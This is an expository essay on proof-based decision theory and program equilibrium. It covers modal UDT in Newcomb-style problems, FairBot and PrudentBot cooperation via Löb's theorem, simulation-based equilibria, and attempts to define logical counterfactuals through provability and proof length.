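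FairBot does defect against that opponent, but PA can't prove it, because it isn't true at stage 1. Proving that a program falls back on its default requires proving that its search fails, and PA can't prove that about any search for a proof in PA. PA+1 adds the axiom "PA is consistent", which excludes stage 1, so PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects. Barasz and colleagues use PA+1 for this purpose in a second program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a constant defector. The obstacle is easy to overlook. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on this kind of reasoning, the post's author describes being surprised that even proving FairBot's defection against a constant defector required a consistency assumption.

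### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that needs a proof

Consider a predictor that fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent takes one box:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if PA proves "A()=1" else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

There are four conceivable payoffs. The agent tests them from best to worst, and for each payoff it tests both actions:

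```
def A():
    for u in (1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0):
        for a in (1, 2):
            if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
                return a
    return default
```

As written, the agent tests one-boxing (action 1) before two-boxing (action 2). The stages then go as follows:

| Stage | First test that succeeds | Action | Second box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | action 1 implies 1,001,000 | 1 | full | 1,000,000 |
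| 2 | action 2 implies 1,001,000 | 2 | full | 1,001,000 |
| 3 | action 2 implies 1,001,000 | 2 | empty | 1,000 |
| 4 | action 1 implies 1,000,000 | 1 | empty | 0 |
| 5 and later | none | default | empty | 0 or 1,000 |

At stage 1 any test would succeed, so the first one does, and the agent takes one box. "PA proves A()=1" is also true at this stage, so the box is full.

At stage 2, "action 1 implies 1,001,000" fails, because the agent took action 1 (one box) at stage 1 and got 1,000,000. The agent did not take action 2 (both boxes) at stage 1, so every implication about action 2 holds vacuously, including "action 2 implies 1,001,000". The agent therefore takes both boxes. The second box is still full, because the agent took only one box at stage 1.

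At stage 3, the implication that led to success at stage 2 still holds, so the agent takes both boxes again. But because it took both boxes at stage 2, "A()=1" is no longer provable, and the second box is empty from stage 3 on.

The payoff of 1,000 at stage 3 refutes "action 2 implies 1,001,000". The next test, "action 1 implies 1,000,000", still holds because the agent has taken action 1 only at stage 1. So at stage 4 the agent takes one box, finds it empty and gets 0.

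By stage 5, action 1 has led to payoffs of 1,000,000 and 0, and action 2 has led to payoffs of 1,001,000 and 1,000. No single payoff holds for either action at all earlier stages, so all eight tests fail, and they can't succeed later. The agent then returns its default, getting 0 if the default is one-boxing and 1,000 if it is two-boxing.

With one-boxing as the default, the agent takes one box, but the predictor still leaves it empty. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof in PA that the agent one-boxes, and PA can't prove that the agent's eight searches all fail. A program consisting only of "return 1" takes one box at every stage, so PA proves that it one-boxes, and it gets 1,000,000. The two programs take the same action but get different payoffs, so this world violates Benson-Tilsen's condition that only the action matters.

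Now let the agent test two-boxing first for each payoff:

| Stage | First test that succeeds | Action | Second box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | action 2 implies 1,001,000 | 2 | full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | action 2 implies 1,001,000 | 2 | empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | action 1 implies 1,001,000 | 1 | empty | 0 |
| 4 and later | action 1 implies 0 | 1 | empty | 0 |

Here the agent takes both boxes at stage 1, so the second box is empty from stage 2 on. At stage 3, "action 2 implies 1,001,000" has failed, and the agent switches to one-boxing, because any claim about its payoff is still vacuously provable. It gets 0. From stage 4 on, action 2 has led to two different payoffs and action 1 only to 0, so the only test that succeeds is the last on the list, "action 1 implies 0". The agent takes one box, gets nothing, and never reaches its default.

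PA has a short proof of that eighth and last implication. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's first test would succeed and it would take both boxes, so if the agent takes one box, PA is consistent. If PA proved that the agent takes one box, it would therefore also prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So if the agent takes one box, the predictor has found no proof that it does, and the box is empty.

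The agent takes one box because PA proves that doing so brings the worst possible payoff, while PA doesn't prove any payoff for taking both. If we removed the two tests for a payoff of 0, the agent would take its default action here too, which would get it 1,000 if the default were two-boxing.

The predictor also has a default, which is to leave the box empty. Suppose it instead fills the box unless PA proves that the agent takes both. The agent that tests one-boxing first takes one box at stage 1, so PA never proves that it takes both, and the box is full from stage 2 on. "Action 2 implies 1,001,000" then holds at every stage, and the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000.

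### The order in the published code

Two of the researchers who wrote *Robust Cooperation* also wrote a program to check its results. In February 2015, MIRI researchers extended the program to run modal UDT and tried it on Newcomb's problem with this kind of predictor. In the program's output, the agent took its default action. The researchers had earlier derived a different answer on a whiteboard. They rechecked that proof and found a mistake, and the corrected proof agreed with the program.

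The two tables show that this result depends on the test order. The published function takes the strength of the proof system, the world and the default action as inputs, but not the test order. It loops through the payoffs and actions in the order the problem definition lists them. Since the default decided the outcome, that definition must have listed one-boxing first.

A stronger proof system doesn't change this conclusion. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+1 while the predictor still uses PA, stage 1 no longer counts for the agent's tests. If the agent tests one-boxing first, its default still determines its choice. If it tests two-boxing first, it can now prove that taking both boxes pays 1,000, so it takes both regardless of its default.

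### Part of the theory or an input to it

The user supplies the default to the function, just as they supply the world. This is defensible for the problems Slepnev designed the agent for, in which every action provably leads to some outcome. The search always succeeds on those problems, so the default makes no difference and "choose any" is a reasonable instruction.

A definition proposed in the comments on cousin_it's post identifies a decision theory with a set of formulas, one for each action, that state when the agent takes that action. Changing the agent's default action changes these formulas, so the default is part of the theory. Including the default seems better than leaving it out, because other programs can respond to the difference.

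A mirror image of FairBot shows what is at stake. It defects if PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. This may look just as fair, but FairBot takes advantage of it:

1. At stage 1 every proof exists, so FairBot cooperates and its mirror image defects.
2. At stage 2 FairBot has no proof that its opponent cooperates, so it defects. The mirror image has no proof that FairBot defects, because FairBot cooperated at stage 1, so it cooperates.
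3. Nothing changes after that. FairBot defects by default, PA can't prove that it does, and the mirror image keeps cooperating.

FairBot never cooperates with a defector as long as PA is sound, and it owes this guarantee to its default.

A default action can also let one agent get the full payoff from two predictors that reward different actions. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests an agent that does one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. Suppose one world gives a utility of 10 if the agent takes action 1 and PA+100 proves that it does, and a second world does the same for action 2. The agent can take action 1 if PA proves "U()=10", and otherwise action 2. In the first world, its search succeeds at every stage. In the second, it takes action 1 at stage 1 and gets 0, so its search fails from stage 2 on and it takes action 2. PA+100 can prove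 that it takes action 2 despite the exception at stage 1, because PA+100 repeats the step from PA to PA+1 a hundred times and so can prove statements that fail only in the first 100 stages. The agent therefore gets 10 in both worlds, which no program that always takes the same action can do.

If the default is part of the theory, the theory should give a reason for choosing it. In the provability version of Newcomb's problem, someone who has worked through the first table would choose two-boxing as the default, but that person has already done the reasoning the agent was supposed to do.

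The same post discusses "escalating" modal UDT, in which the agent moves up to the next theory in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on each time a search fails, so its later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed. In the Newcomb example, the agent eventually proves that taking both boxes yields 1,000, and it takes both regardless of which action it tests first or what its default is. It still gets 999,000 less than "return 1" does. The post also constructs a world with a PA+100 predictor and payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 in which a program that always takes the same action does better than the escalating agent.

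## Recognising copies of oneself written in different code

A predictor that relies on finding a proof can miss an action the agent takes. Another kind of predictor is accurate because it runs the same computation as the agent. Its code may look different, for instance because someone else wrote it, and the agent then has to work out that the prediction depends on its own decision.

Proof search can recognise copies of the agent that are written in different code. This is its main advantage over the simpler method of replacing each visible call to A() with a constant and running the result. When Fallenstein asked in the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* what proof search added to that method, Slepnev replied, "Admittedly, not much," and named only this ability.

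### From a proof of equality to a decision

In U2(), the version of Newcomb's problem with a separate predictor, replacing the one visible call to A() favours taking both boxes. If S proves "predictor()=A()", proof search favours taking only one.

Such a proof can be short even if both programs run for a very long time. Suppose predictor() is the 2010 agent with every variable renamed. The two runs start in matching states, and if they match at one step, they match at the next. By induction, they end with the same output. If predictor() instead checks the same strings in reverse order, the runs no longer match step by step. But S can prove that both programs find the same theorems and return the action with the highest payoff, so they agree as long as they break ties the same way.

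The rest takes only a few lines:

1. S proves "predictor()=A()".
2. Assume A()=1. Then predictor()=1, so the second box holds 1,000,000. The last line adds nothing, and U2()=1000000.
3. Assume A()=2. Then predictor()=2, so the second box is empty. The last line adds 1,000, and U2()=1000.
4. The agent now has a payoff for each action, and returns 1.

The proof in the first step must show that the outputs are equal without showing what they are, because a proof of the agent's own action would bring back the spurious implications. S could also prove the equality by tracing both programs to the end, but that proof is far too long for the agent to find before it decides.

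The agent can use any provable connection between the outputs of predictor() and A() that determines what is in the box, not only equality. For example, if S proves that predictor() always returns the opposite of A(), then taking one box implies a payoff of 0 and taking both implies 1,001,000, so the agent takes both.

The agent's proof limit must also be large enough for the whole argument. Suppose the proof of equality takes 6,000 bits, the remaining lines take 3,000, and the limit is 8,000. The agent can prove that the predictor matches it, but can't prove either payoff within the limit. An agent that compares lower bounds would still find short proofs that one-boxing pays at least 0 and two-boxing at least 1,000. So it would take both boxes, as a causal decision theorist does, and get 1,000.

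### A world program without the agent's code

The agent's code needn't appear in the world program at all. In Nesov's example of this, another program takes the boxes, here called body():

```
def U4():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if body() == 2 else 0)
```

Both predictor() and body() always return the same action as A(), but the agent identifies itself only as A(). Because the program contains no calls to A(), the method of replacing calls leaves it unchanged. The method therefore computes the same payoff for both actions and gives no basis for choosing between them. An agent that proves predictor() and body() equal to A() derives the same two payoffs as before and takes one box.

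It may manage to prove only one of the equalities. An agent that compares lower bounds would then reason as follows:

| What S proves in time | Lower bound for one box | Lower bound for both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | one box |
| Only predictor()=A() | 1,000,000 | 0 | one box |
| Only body()=A() | 0 | 1,000 | both boxes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | a tie |

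The agent therefore gets the full 1,000,000 as long as it recognises the predictor, even if it never finds out which program takes the boxes. If it recognises only body(), it gets 999,000 less.

### What the agent may fail to prove

No program can decide in every case whether two others return the same value. For any program T, "return 1" and "run T, then return 1" return the same value exactly when T halts, so a general test for equality would solve the halting problem.

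If two programs halt, PA can prove any true equality between their outputs by tracing both runs, but there may be no proof short enough to be useful. Programs can return the same value even if their code is unrelated. Suppose predictor() is just "return 2". The agent proves that one-boxing pays 0 and two-boxing pays 1,000, so it takes both boxes. The prediction is correct, but S has no short proof of "predictor()=A()", because that would give a short proof that the agent takes both boxes. In this case the agent loses nothing by failing to prove the equality, since the second box is empty whatever it does.

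A proof-search agent can lose a great deal when its connection to a predictor is real but S can't prove it. Take the halting-oracle agent with PA as S, and let it test action 1 first when it applies the chicken rule. Let the predictor return A() if PA is consistent and the opposite action if it isn't. PA is consistent, so the predictor is always right and its output depends on the agent's. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the two outputs are equal. If PA were inconsistent, the chicken rule would make the agent take one box, the predictor would return 2, and the payoff would be 0. PA therefore can't prove that one-boxing pays 1,000,000. Working through the stages of provability shows that PA proves a payoff of 0 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes. A longer search wouldn't help, because the oracle already covers proofs of every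 length.

### Two programs that look for a proof that they agree

Slepnev had already used a proof of equality in *AI cooperation in practice*, before he wrote the general agent. The post is about a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that know their own and each other's source code. Each searches for a proof that they return the same action. With C for cooperating and D for defecting, the programs are:

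```
def A():
    if S proves "A()=B()" in at most N bits:
        return C
    return D

def B():
    if S proves "A()=B()" in at most M bits:
        return C
    return D
```

The idea came from Yudkowsky, who had proposed cooperating with exactly those opponents whose cooperation depends on one's own in the same way. Slepnev wrote that the methods known until then worked only for programs that recognise each other's text. He wanted one that would also work between a human-made AI and an "extraterrestrial crystalloid AI".

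"A()=B()" would be true whether both programs cooperated or both defected. One reader concluded that they must cooperate, because if both searches failed, both programs would defect, which would show that their outputs were equal. The reader proposed adding this reasoning to the code, so that a program about to return D would return C instead. Slepnev pointed out that such a program would cooperate with everyone. The reader had also confused truth with provability, since two programs can return the same action without being able to prove beforehand that they will.

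Löb's theorem shows that they do cooperate:

1. Suppose S has a proof of "A()=B()" that fits within both limits.
2. Both searches find it, so both programs return C, and their outputs are equal.
3. S can verify this from the code, so it proves "if S proves A()=B(), then A()=B()".
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A()=B()".
5. Both programs find this proof and cooperate, provided that it fits within the smaller limit.

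Because proof length is limited, the argument needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem, and Slepnev tracked the proof lengths through each step. A reader asked whether the proof might always be longer than the limit, however high the limit was set. Slepnev had only a rough argument that it wouldn't, based on the fact that an enormous limit can be written in few symbols. He had been studying the subject for four days and warned that his proof might be wrong, but later work confirmed the result.

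The two programs may also use different theories. Slepnev handled this by replacing "S proves" with "both theories prove" throughout the argument. Barasz and colleagues give a condition under which this works for FairBot, which cooperates if it proves that its opponent does. The theories must share a core that supports the Löbian argument, and the core must be able to prove that both theories contain it. For example, two FairBots cooperate when one uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent" and the other uses PA plus "PA is consistent". These theories contradict each other, but both contain PA.

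### Opponents that never change their action

Suppose B() always returns D. If A() cooperated, it would have found a proof in S of "A()=B()" although the two actions differ. Tracing the run would also give a proof in S that they differ, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, it has no proof of "A()=B()" within the limit, and A() defects. The search is finite, so A() always returns something.

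One reader thought that this led to a paradox. When A() defects, its action equals B()'s, so it seems that A() should notice this and cooperate, but then the actions would differ and A() should defect after all. A program that cooperated exactly when the two actions *were* equal would be impossible against a constant defector. Slepnev's program avoids the paradox because it cooperates only if it finds a *proof* that they are equal. The short argument that A() defects assumes that S is consistent, which S can't prove, so A() can't use that argument.

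A() cooperates with a program B() that always returns C, although it could have defected without losing B()'s cooperation. If S proves "A()=B()", then A() returns C and the equality holds, so by Löb's theorem S does prove it.

### Comparing source texts

Two exact copies can cooperate much more easily. Each program contains its own text, compares it with its opponent's, and cooperates only if they are identical. McAfee and Howard described programs like this in the 1980s, and Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot. It needs no proofs, and no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

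CliqueBot's weakness is that trivial differences in code can prevent cooperation. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies programs that read each other's code, gives the example of an extra space. In another example, one person writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". These programs defect against each other. Such changes barely affect a program that searches for proofs, because S can easily prove that they don't alter the program's output. One could give CliqueBot a list of approved texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that all the reasoning about whom to trust would then happen outside the program.

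In the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, a reader suggested that each program hand the other a proof, which would avoid the long search. A program would cooperate if the proof it received showed that its opponent cooperated with anyone who supplied a valid proof. This definition of "valid" refers to itself and can be written in many ways. Slepnev doubted that programs using different versions of it would accept each other's proofs. The reader agreed that it was "quining cooperation all over again", since it would work only between programs with sufficiently similar code.

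Defining which differences a program should ignore is difficult. One natural test is whether it treats two opponents alike if they behave alike. But Filan points out that the two differently worded programs above don't behave alike, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. The test therefore doesn't require anyone to treat them the same. Barasz and colleagues show that CliqueBot still fails the test. They consider a rewritten version that looks for the *original's* text. This version treats every opponent exactly as the original does, yet the original cooperates with itself and defects against the rewritten version. FairBot passes the test, as do all programs whose actions depend only on provability in the way that provability logic describes.

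In 2012 Slepnev took another approach and defined a whole class of programs that cooperate with one another. A program belongs to the class if it meets two conditions:

- It never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.
- S can prove in at most N symbols that the program cooperates whenever S has a proof, up to some longer limit, that its action equals its opponent's.

For any two programs in the class, the two short proofs can be combined in S to show that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both cooperate. The bounded form of Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists, if the longer limit is high enough. The programs may have different code, higher limits or stronger theories. Neither author could gain by submitting a different program, because the first condition rules out defecting against a cooperator.

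### Why this is not the general agent

The programs in *AI cooperation in practice* don't maximise utility, and the payoffs appear nowhere in their code. Slepnev saw that mutual cooperation was a good outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and chose which sentence the programs try to prove and which action they take if they find a proof. The general agent has to reach mutual cooperation by proving the utility of each action.

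Recognising a copy is easy if the agent can prove that its opponent always returns the same action as it does. But two general agents that differ only in their proof limits face the same obstacle as an agent that tries to predict itself. The one with the higher limit might find a proof, too long for the other, that defecting yields 100,000, and a proof in S can't rule this out by assuming that S is consistent. The agents may still be able to prove in some other way that they agree. Slepnev's two programs avoid the problem because both look for a proof of the same sentence, and once they find one, no other theorem can change what they do.

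Nesov tried in the comments to generalise Slepnev's method. The simplest program in his sketch, preserved in another copy of *AI cooperation in practice*, returns "Cooperate" if it proves A()==B(). His general version lists all pairs of actions for the two players, from its own highest payoff to its lowest. It tries to prove that each pair in turn will be the outcome, and plays its own action from the first pair for which it finds a proof. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it starts with the pair in which it defects and its opponent cooperates, so it can exploit an opponent that always cooperates. It tests mutual cooperation next.

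A reader found a gap in this scheme. To apply Löb's theorem to mutual cooperation, S has to prove that if it proves both players cooperate, then they do. But each player cooperates only if its first search has failed, and S can't in general prove that a search failed. Nesov agreed, and found it "a bit disturbing" that nobody had noticed sooner. He felt there should be a way out but didn't see one. A commenter suggested setting a much lower limit for the first search, so that a proof within the second limit could check every candidate proof in the first search. The second limit might then have to be exponentially larger. Another suggestion was to add the failure of the first search as an axiom for the second.

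Unequal payoffs also cause trouble for Nesov's scheme. Suppose both players want to choose the same option, but A() prefers X and B() prefers Y. A() first looks for a proof that both choose X, and B() for a proof that both choose Y. If S proved that both choose X, A() would choose X at once, but B() would do so only if it had found no proof that both choose Y. S can't prove that B() has found no such proof, so the Löbian argument for X fails, as does the argument for Y. A reader who asked about players with different rankings was told that the scheme "doesn't solve the bargaining problem".

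Slepnev thought that bargaining and enforcement should be studied separately. Comparing texts and searching for Löbian proofs are both methods of enforcement. A good method lets players carry out almost any agreement they consider fair, but neither of these determines which agreement is fair. In the same discussion, Nesov showed how two programs could hand their decisions to a pair of procedures, say Foo() and Bar(), if they proved that both would do so. The programs wouldn't need to know in advance what the procedures would choose. Foo() and Bar() could contain a bargaining method, but someone would still have to design it, and both programs would have to look for a proof about the same pair.

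### Later work on programs that read each other's code

Barasz and colleagues took up the problem at a workshop in April 2013, and in their paper they credit the central result on FairBot to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. LaVictoire traced FairBot to the 2010 post when he announced the paper in 2013, although the program in that post looks for a proof that "A()=B()", while FairBot looks for a proof that B() returns C. Without proof limits, the two tests give the same answer against any opponent program B(). If S proves "A()=B()", then A() returns C, and S can prove this and conclude that B() returns C too. Conversely, if S proves that B() returns C, the argument about the constant cooperator shows that S proves the equality.

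The paper proves, without using the fact that their actions are equal, that two differently written FairBots cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement that the first cooperates and Q the statement that the second does. From the code, PA proves "if PA proves P, then Q" and "if PA proves Q, then P". So if PA proves both P and Q, both are true. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves P and Q.

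PrudentBot also checks how its opponent treats a constant defector, which lets it defect against constant cooperators. The paper proves that agents in the class it studies need some such check on a third program. If an agent considers only what PA proves about its opponent's action towards it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it can't distinguish FairBot from a constant cooperator, because PA proves that both cooperate with it.

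These results didn't enable the general agent to play such games. In 2013 LaVictoire still hoped for an implementation of UDT or timeless decision theory in this setting. The paper's open problems include games with several attractive outcomes and games where three players must agree on how to divide a prize.

Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two FairBots with limited proof searches still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), presents the result as a criterion for cooperating without being exploitable. A later work, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, gives five ways to reach cooperation by proof without using Löb's theorem.

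By then several different programs could cooperate with their own copies, but it wasn't clear whether they would cooperate with one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that four of them do. Two are FairBot and a slightly relaxed PrudentBot. A third, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This condition is close to one of the general agent's moral arguments. CIMCIC needs no Löbian reasoning against an exact copy, because both halves of the implication are then the same statement.

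The fourth program uses simulation. With a small probability ε it cooperates at once, and otherwise it runs its opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the result. Without the chance of cooperating at once, two such programs would simulate each other forever. In Oesterheld's version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4. A program that always defects against the simulator gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. As long as ε is at most 2/3, this is no better than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

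CIMCIC and the simulator cooperate because the simulator behaves almost like a copy of whatever program it meets. If CIMCIC cooperates, the simulator either cooperates at once or copies CIMCIC's cooperation. PA can prove this from the simulator's code, so CIMCIC cooperates, and the simulator does too. The argument for FairBot also needs Löb's theorem. If PA proves that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and then the simulator does too. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the simulator cooperates, so FairBot cooperates.

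PrudentBot needs the relaxation because the simulator sometimes cooperates with a constant defector by chance. The relaxed version requires only a proof that its opponent defects against a constant defector with at least some chosen probability, which must be no higher than 1 − ε. Any two of the four programs then cooperate with each other, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes programs that simulate their opponents as more practical than programs that search for proofs. Such programs also make no distinction between opponents that act the same. But Oesterheld's original simulator doesn't generally work with three or more players, and it can be slow. Two copies make about 1/ε nested calls on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01, and most of these calls only start another simulation. As Filan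 notes, two FairBots only need to find their proof, whose length doesn't depend on ε.

Oesterheld said in the 2026 interview that he really liked the proof-based approach but wondered what programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan sees the proofs as representing well-founded beliefs that players might have about each other, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for those beliefs too. Oesterheld agreed that the model was partly metaphorical. He also said that robustness, the property these programs were meant to have, was still an intuitive notion without a formal definition, and that a game theorist had found this strange when Oesterheld presented the work.

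## Whether a provable implication says what would happen

The agent treats a proof of "A()=a implies U()=u" as though it meant "if the agent did a, it would get u". The implication relates two numbers that the code already fixes, while the other statement is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if things were different. None of the theorems about these agents settles whether the implication can be used in place of the counterfactual.

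Slepnev's case for the substitution depends on what the agent can derive before it acts. He wrote in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that an agent "could" take both boxes if it can derive a payoff from assuming that it does, and doesn't find out before acting that the assumption is false. He hoped that results like this might someday make separate theories of counterfactuals unnecessary, but he claimed only to have explained an agent's counterfactuals about itself. Fallenstein commented that ordinary decision theory presupposes a notion of "could" because it starts with a list of options, whereas in Slepnev's account the proof search provides one.

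The commenter torekp thought there was less to explain, since counterfactuals follow from physical laws. The ideal gas law, for example, implies that doubling the temperature of a gas in a sealed rigid container would double its pressure. Fallenstein had once hoped to treat decisions this way. For each action, one takes the world's state at the moment of decision, replaces the agent with a version that has chosen that action, and runs the laws of physics forward. This gives a definite answer for every action. But if the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a physical copy of itself, the replacement changes only one of the two players, so defecting always looks better. Fallenstein concluded that one has to ask what would happen if the *program* returned something else, and took Slepnev's post as an answer to that question.

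torekp still wanted to keep both kinds of counterfactual. People can't read their own source code, so they contradict nothing they know by supposing that they take either action, and they rarely deduce the consequences. That seems right about people, but it doesn't help the agent that faces its copy.

### A module that asserts only truths

The 2010 agent's guarantee covers only the payoff of the action the agent takes. As Fallenstein pointed out, the guarantee gives no reason to think the theorems about the other actions describe what those actions would have led to.

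Fallenstein once thought that one could grade probability modules by how much probability they give to false statements. The misleading module refutes this, because both implications it favours turn out to be true, yet it leaves the agent 995 worse off.

No other test of truth would do better, because every implication about the rejected action is true. Fallenstein's expected-payoff calculation treats different payoffs for the same action as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up. This is reasonable for the consequences of an act, but implications with a false premise don't exclude one another. If a module rated each implication by its truth, given the action the agent would take, it would have to assign probability 1 to every implication about the other action. The calculation therefore needs something other than the probability that an implication is true.

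Requiring proof instead of truth isn't enough by itself, because PA eventually proves the same vacuous implications. The agent's protection depends on which proofs it finds before it acts. Slepnev made this point in a 2018 comment on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, where he said that counterfactuals are about what the agent will prove, not about what is true. He pictured the theorems an agent proves before deciding as a finite tree inside the infinite tree of everything its axioms imply. The agent can change the shape of the finite tree by exploring further in one direction than another.

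The post gives a simple example of this dependence on knowledge. Two players each get 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 will choose A. Someone tells player 2 either that player 1 will choose A or that both players will make the same choice. Player 2 chooses A in both cases, and the cases differ only in what player 2 was told. But when considering B, player 2 will hold player 1's choice fixed after hearing the first statement and imagine it changing too after hearing the second.

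This makes the account coherent but has a drawback. If counterfactuals are whatever an agent's search finds in time, two agents with the same theory in the same world can have different counterfactuals, and neither is mistaken unless judged by a standard outside the search.

### Short proofs as a criterion

Spurious proofs work by showing that the agent doesn't take the action, so one possible standard outside the search is that a genuine counterfactual has a short proof that avoids this step. Slepnev had rejected a version of this idea in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, because proof lengths depend on the choice of formal system.

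At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant nevertheless conjectured that the consequence with the much shorter proof is the legitimate one. In Newcomb's problem, "the second box is empty" should be a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for an agent that takes one. The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, and he deliberately left it informal. He didn't define "legitimate" or specify a formal system, and "much shorter" could mean half as long. Most participants expected the conjecture to be false, but after many failed attempts to refute it, they nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

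*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* soon refuted it. Without a length limit on the agent's search, the post's world and agent look like this:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Action 1 should yield 10, since PA is consistent. With a length limit, the proof that it yields 0 is much shorter than the proof that it yields 10. Without a limit, PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=0" and has no proof that action 1 implies any other utility. The stages of provability show why. At the first stage, where PA counts as inconsistent, the agent's search succeeds, so it takes action 1 and gets 0. From the second stage on, that result makes the search fail, so the agent takes action 2. The agent therefore takes action 1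 only at a stage where it gets 0.

Under Garrabrant's criterion, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

According to the post, the error in PA's argument is the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "the agent's search succeeded." This inference is valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause. To work out what would happen if the agent took action 1, one wants to hold the action's causes fixed and follow its effects. In a causal diagram, one does this by cutting the arrows that lead into the action. The post concludes that logic doesn't yet have a good analogue of that cut.

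Some readers tried to defend PA's conclusion. One suggested, mostly without believing it, that the agent might consistently think of its own free choice as making arithmetic inconsistent. Ambient control gives this suggestion some support, because it says that an agent controls whatever provably depends on its action. By that definition, this agent controls whether PA is consistent, which seems to me too much to accept just to keep the definition.

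A more serious defence was that counterfactuals are relative to a state of knowledge, and PA can't prove its own consistency. The discoverer of the counterexample considered this and wasn't satisfied. If PA merely lacked this information, it shouldn't prove any definite payoff for action 1, but it does.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the criterion by adding the facts one wants to hold fixed, even if they contradict the assumption. Let d(Q) be the length of the shortest proof of Q from the chosen axioms. The value of Q is then

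d(not-Q) / (d(Q) + d(not-Q)).

If Q has a proof of length 10 and not-Q has one of length 990, the value of Q is 0.99. In the counterexample, the axioms are those of PA together with "PA is consistent" and "A()=1". These are inconsistent, but one can still prove "U()=10" from them in a few lines by reading the code of U(). The shortest known proof of the opposite has to use Gödel's second theorem, so the value of "U()=10" is close to 1, as intended. According to an update to the post, this version also fails, because of another counterexample from the same person.

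Even without that, the values behave oddly if the axioms lead to a contradiction quickly, because every sentence then has a fairly short proof and no value can be close to 0 or 1. The post suggests this may be a good thing. A mathematician can say a lot about how mathematics would look if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is so long, but very little about how it would look if 0 equalled 1.

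*Counterfactual Induction* later tried to build proof length into logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by running a market among betting programs. The resulting values aren't probabilities. The post gives an example with four events, exactly one of which happens, where every set of one, two or three events has a value of about 1/2. Probabilities for the four sets of three events would add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the sets, but the values add up to only about 2. A trader could buy bets on all four sets for about 2 and collect 3. The post therefore gives up the rule that the probabilities of exclusive events add up, and keeps only the weaker rule that the whole is worth no more than the sum of its parts.

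### An action that pays best unless PA refutes it

One can drop proof length and keep the other half of the criterion. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein says that action a leads to payoff u if two conditions hold:

- PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u".
- PA does not prove "A() is not a".

If the second condition holds, no proof in PA can rely on a refutation of the action, so Slepnev's objection about proof length doesn't apply. The definition assigns no payoff to an action if PA refutes the action or can't prove which payoff it implies. When every action leads to some payoff in this sense, modal UDT takes the action that leads to the best one.

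Fallenstein then found a world in which the definition gives an answer for every action, and one of the answers seems wrong:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    return 0 if PA proves "A() is not 1" else 10
```

PA is sound, so if the agent takes action 1, PA doesn't prove that the agent avoids action 1. Action 1 should therefore yield 10, and a program consisting only of "return 1" does get 10. Modal UDT, however, takes action 2 and gets 5.

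Suppose the agent tests action 1 first for each payoff. At the first stage everything is provable, so the agent takes action 1. The payoff is 0 because "A() is not 1" is provable there. At the second stage, the agent can't prove that action 1 yields 10, and takes action 2 because it has a vacuous proof that action 2 yields 10. From the third stage on, it takes action 2 because it can prove that action 2 yields 5. The agent therefore takes action 1 only where it yields 0, and PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=0". But PA doesn't refute "A()=1", since the agent takes action 1 at the first stage. Both of Fallenstein's conditions hold, so action 1 "leads to" 0.

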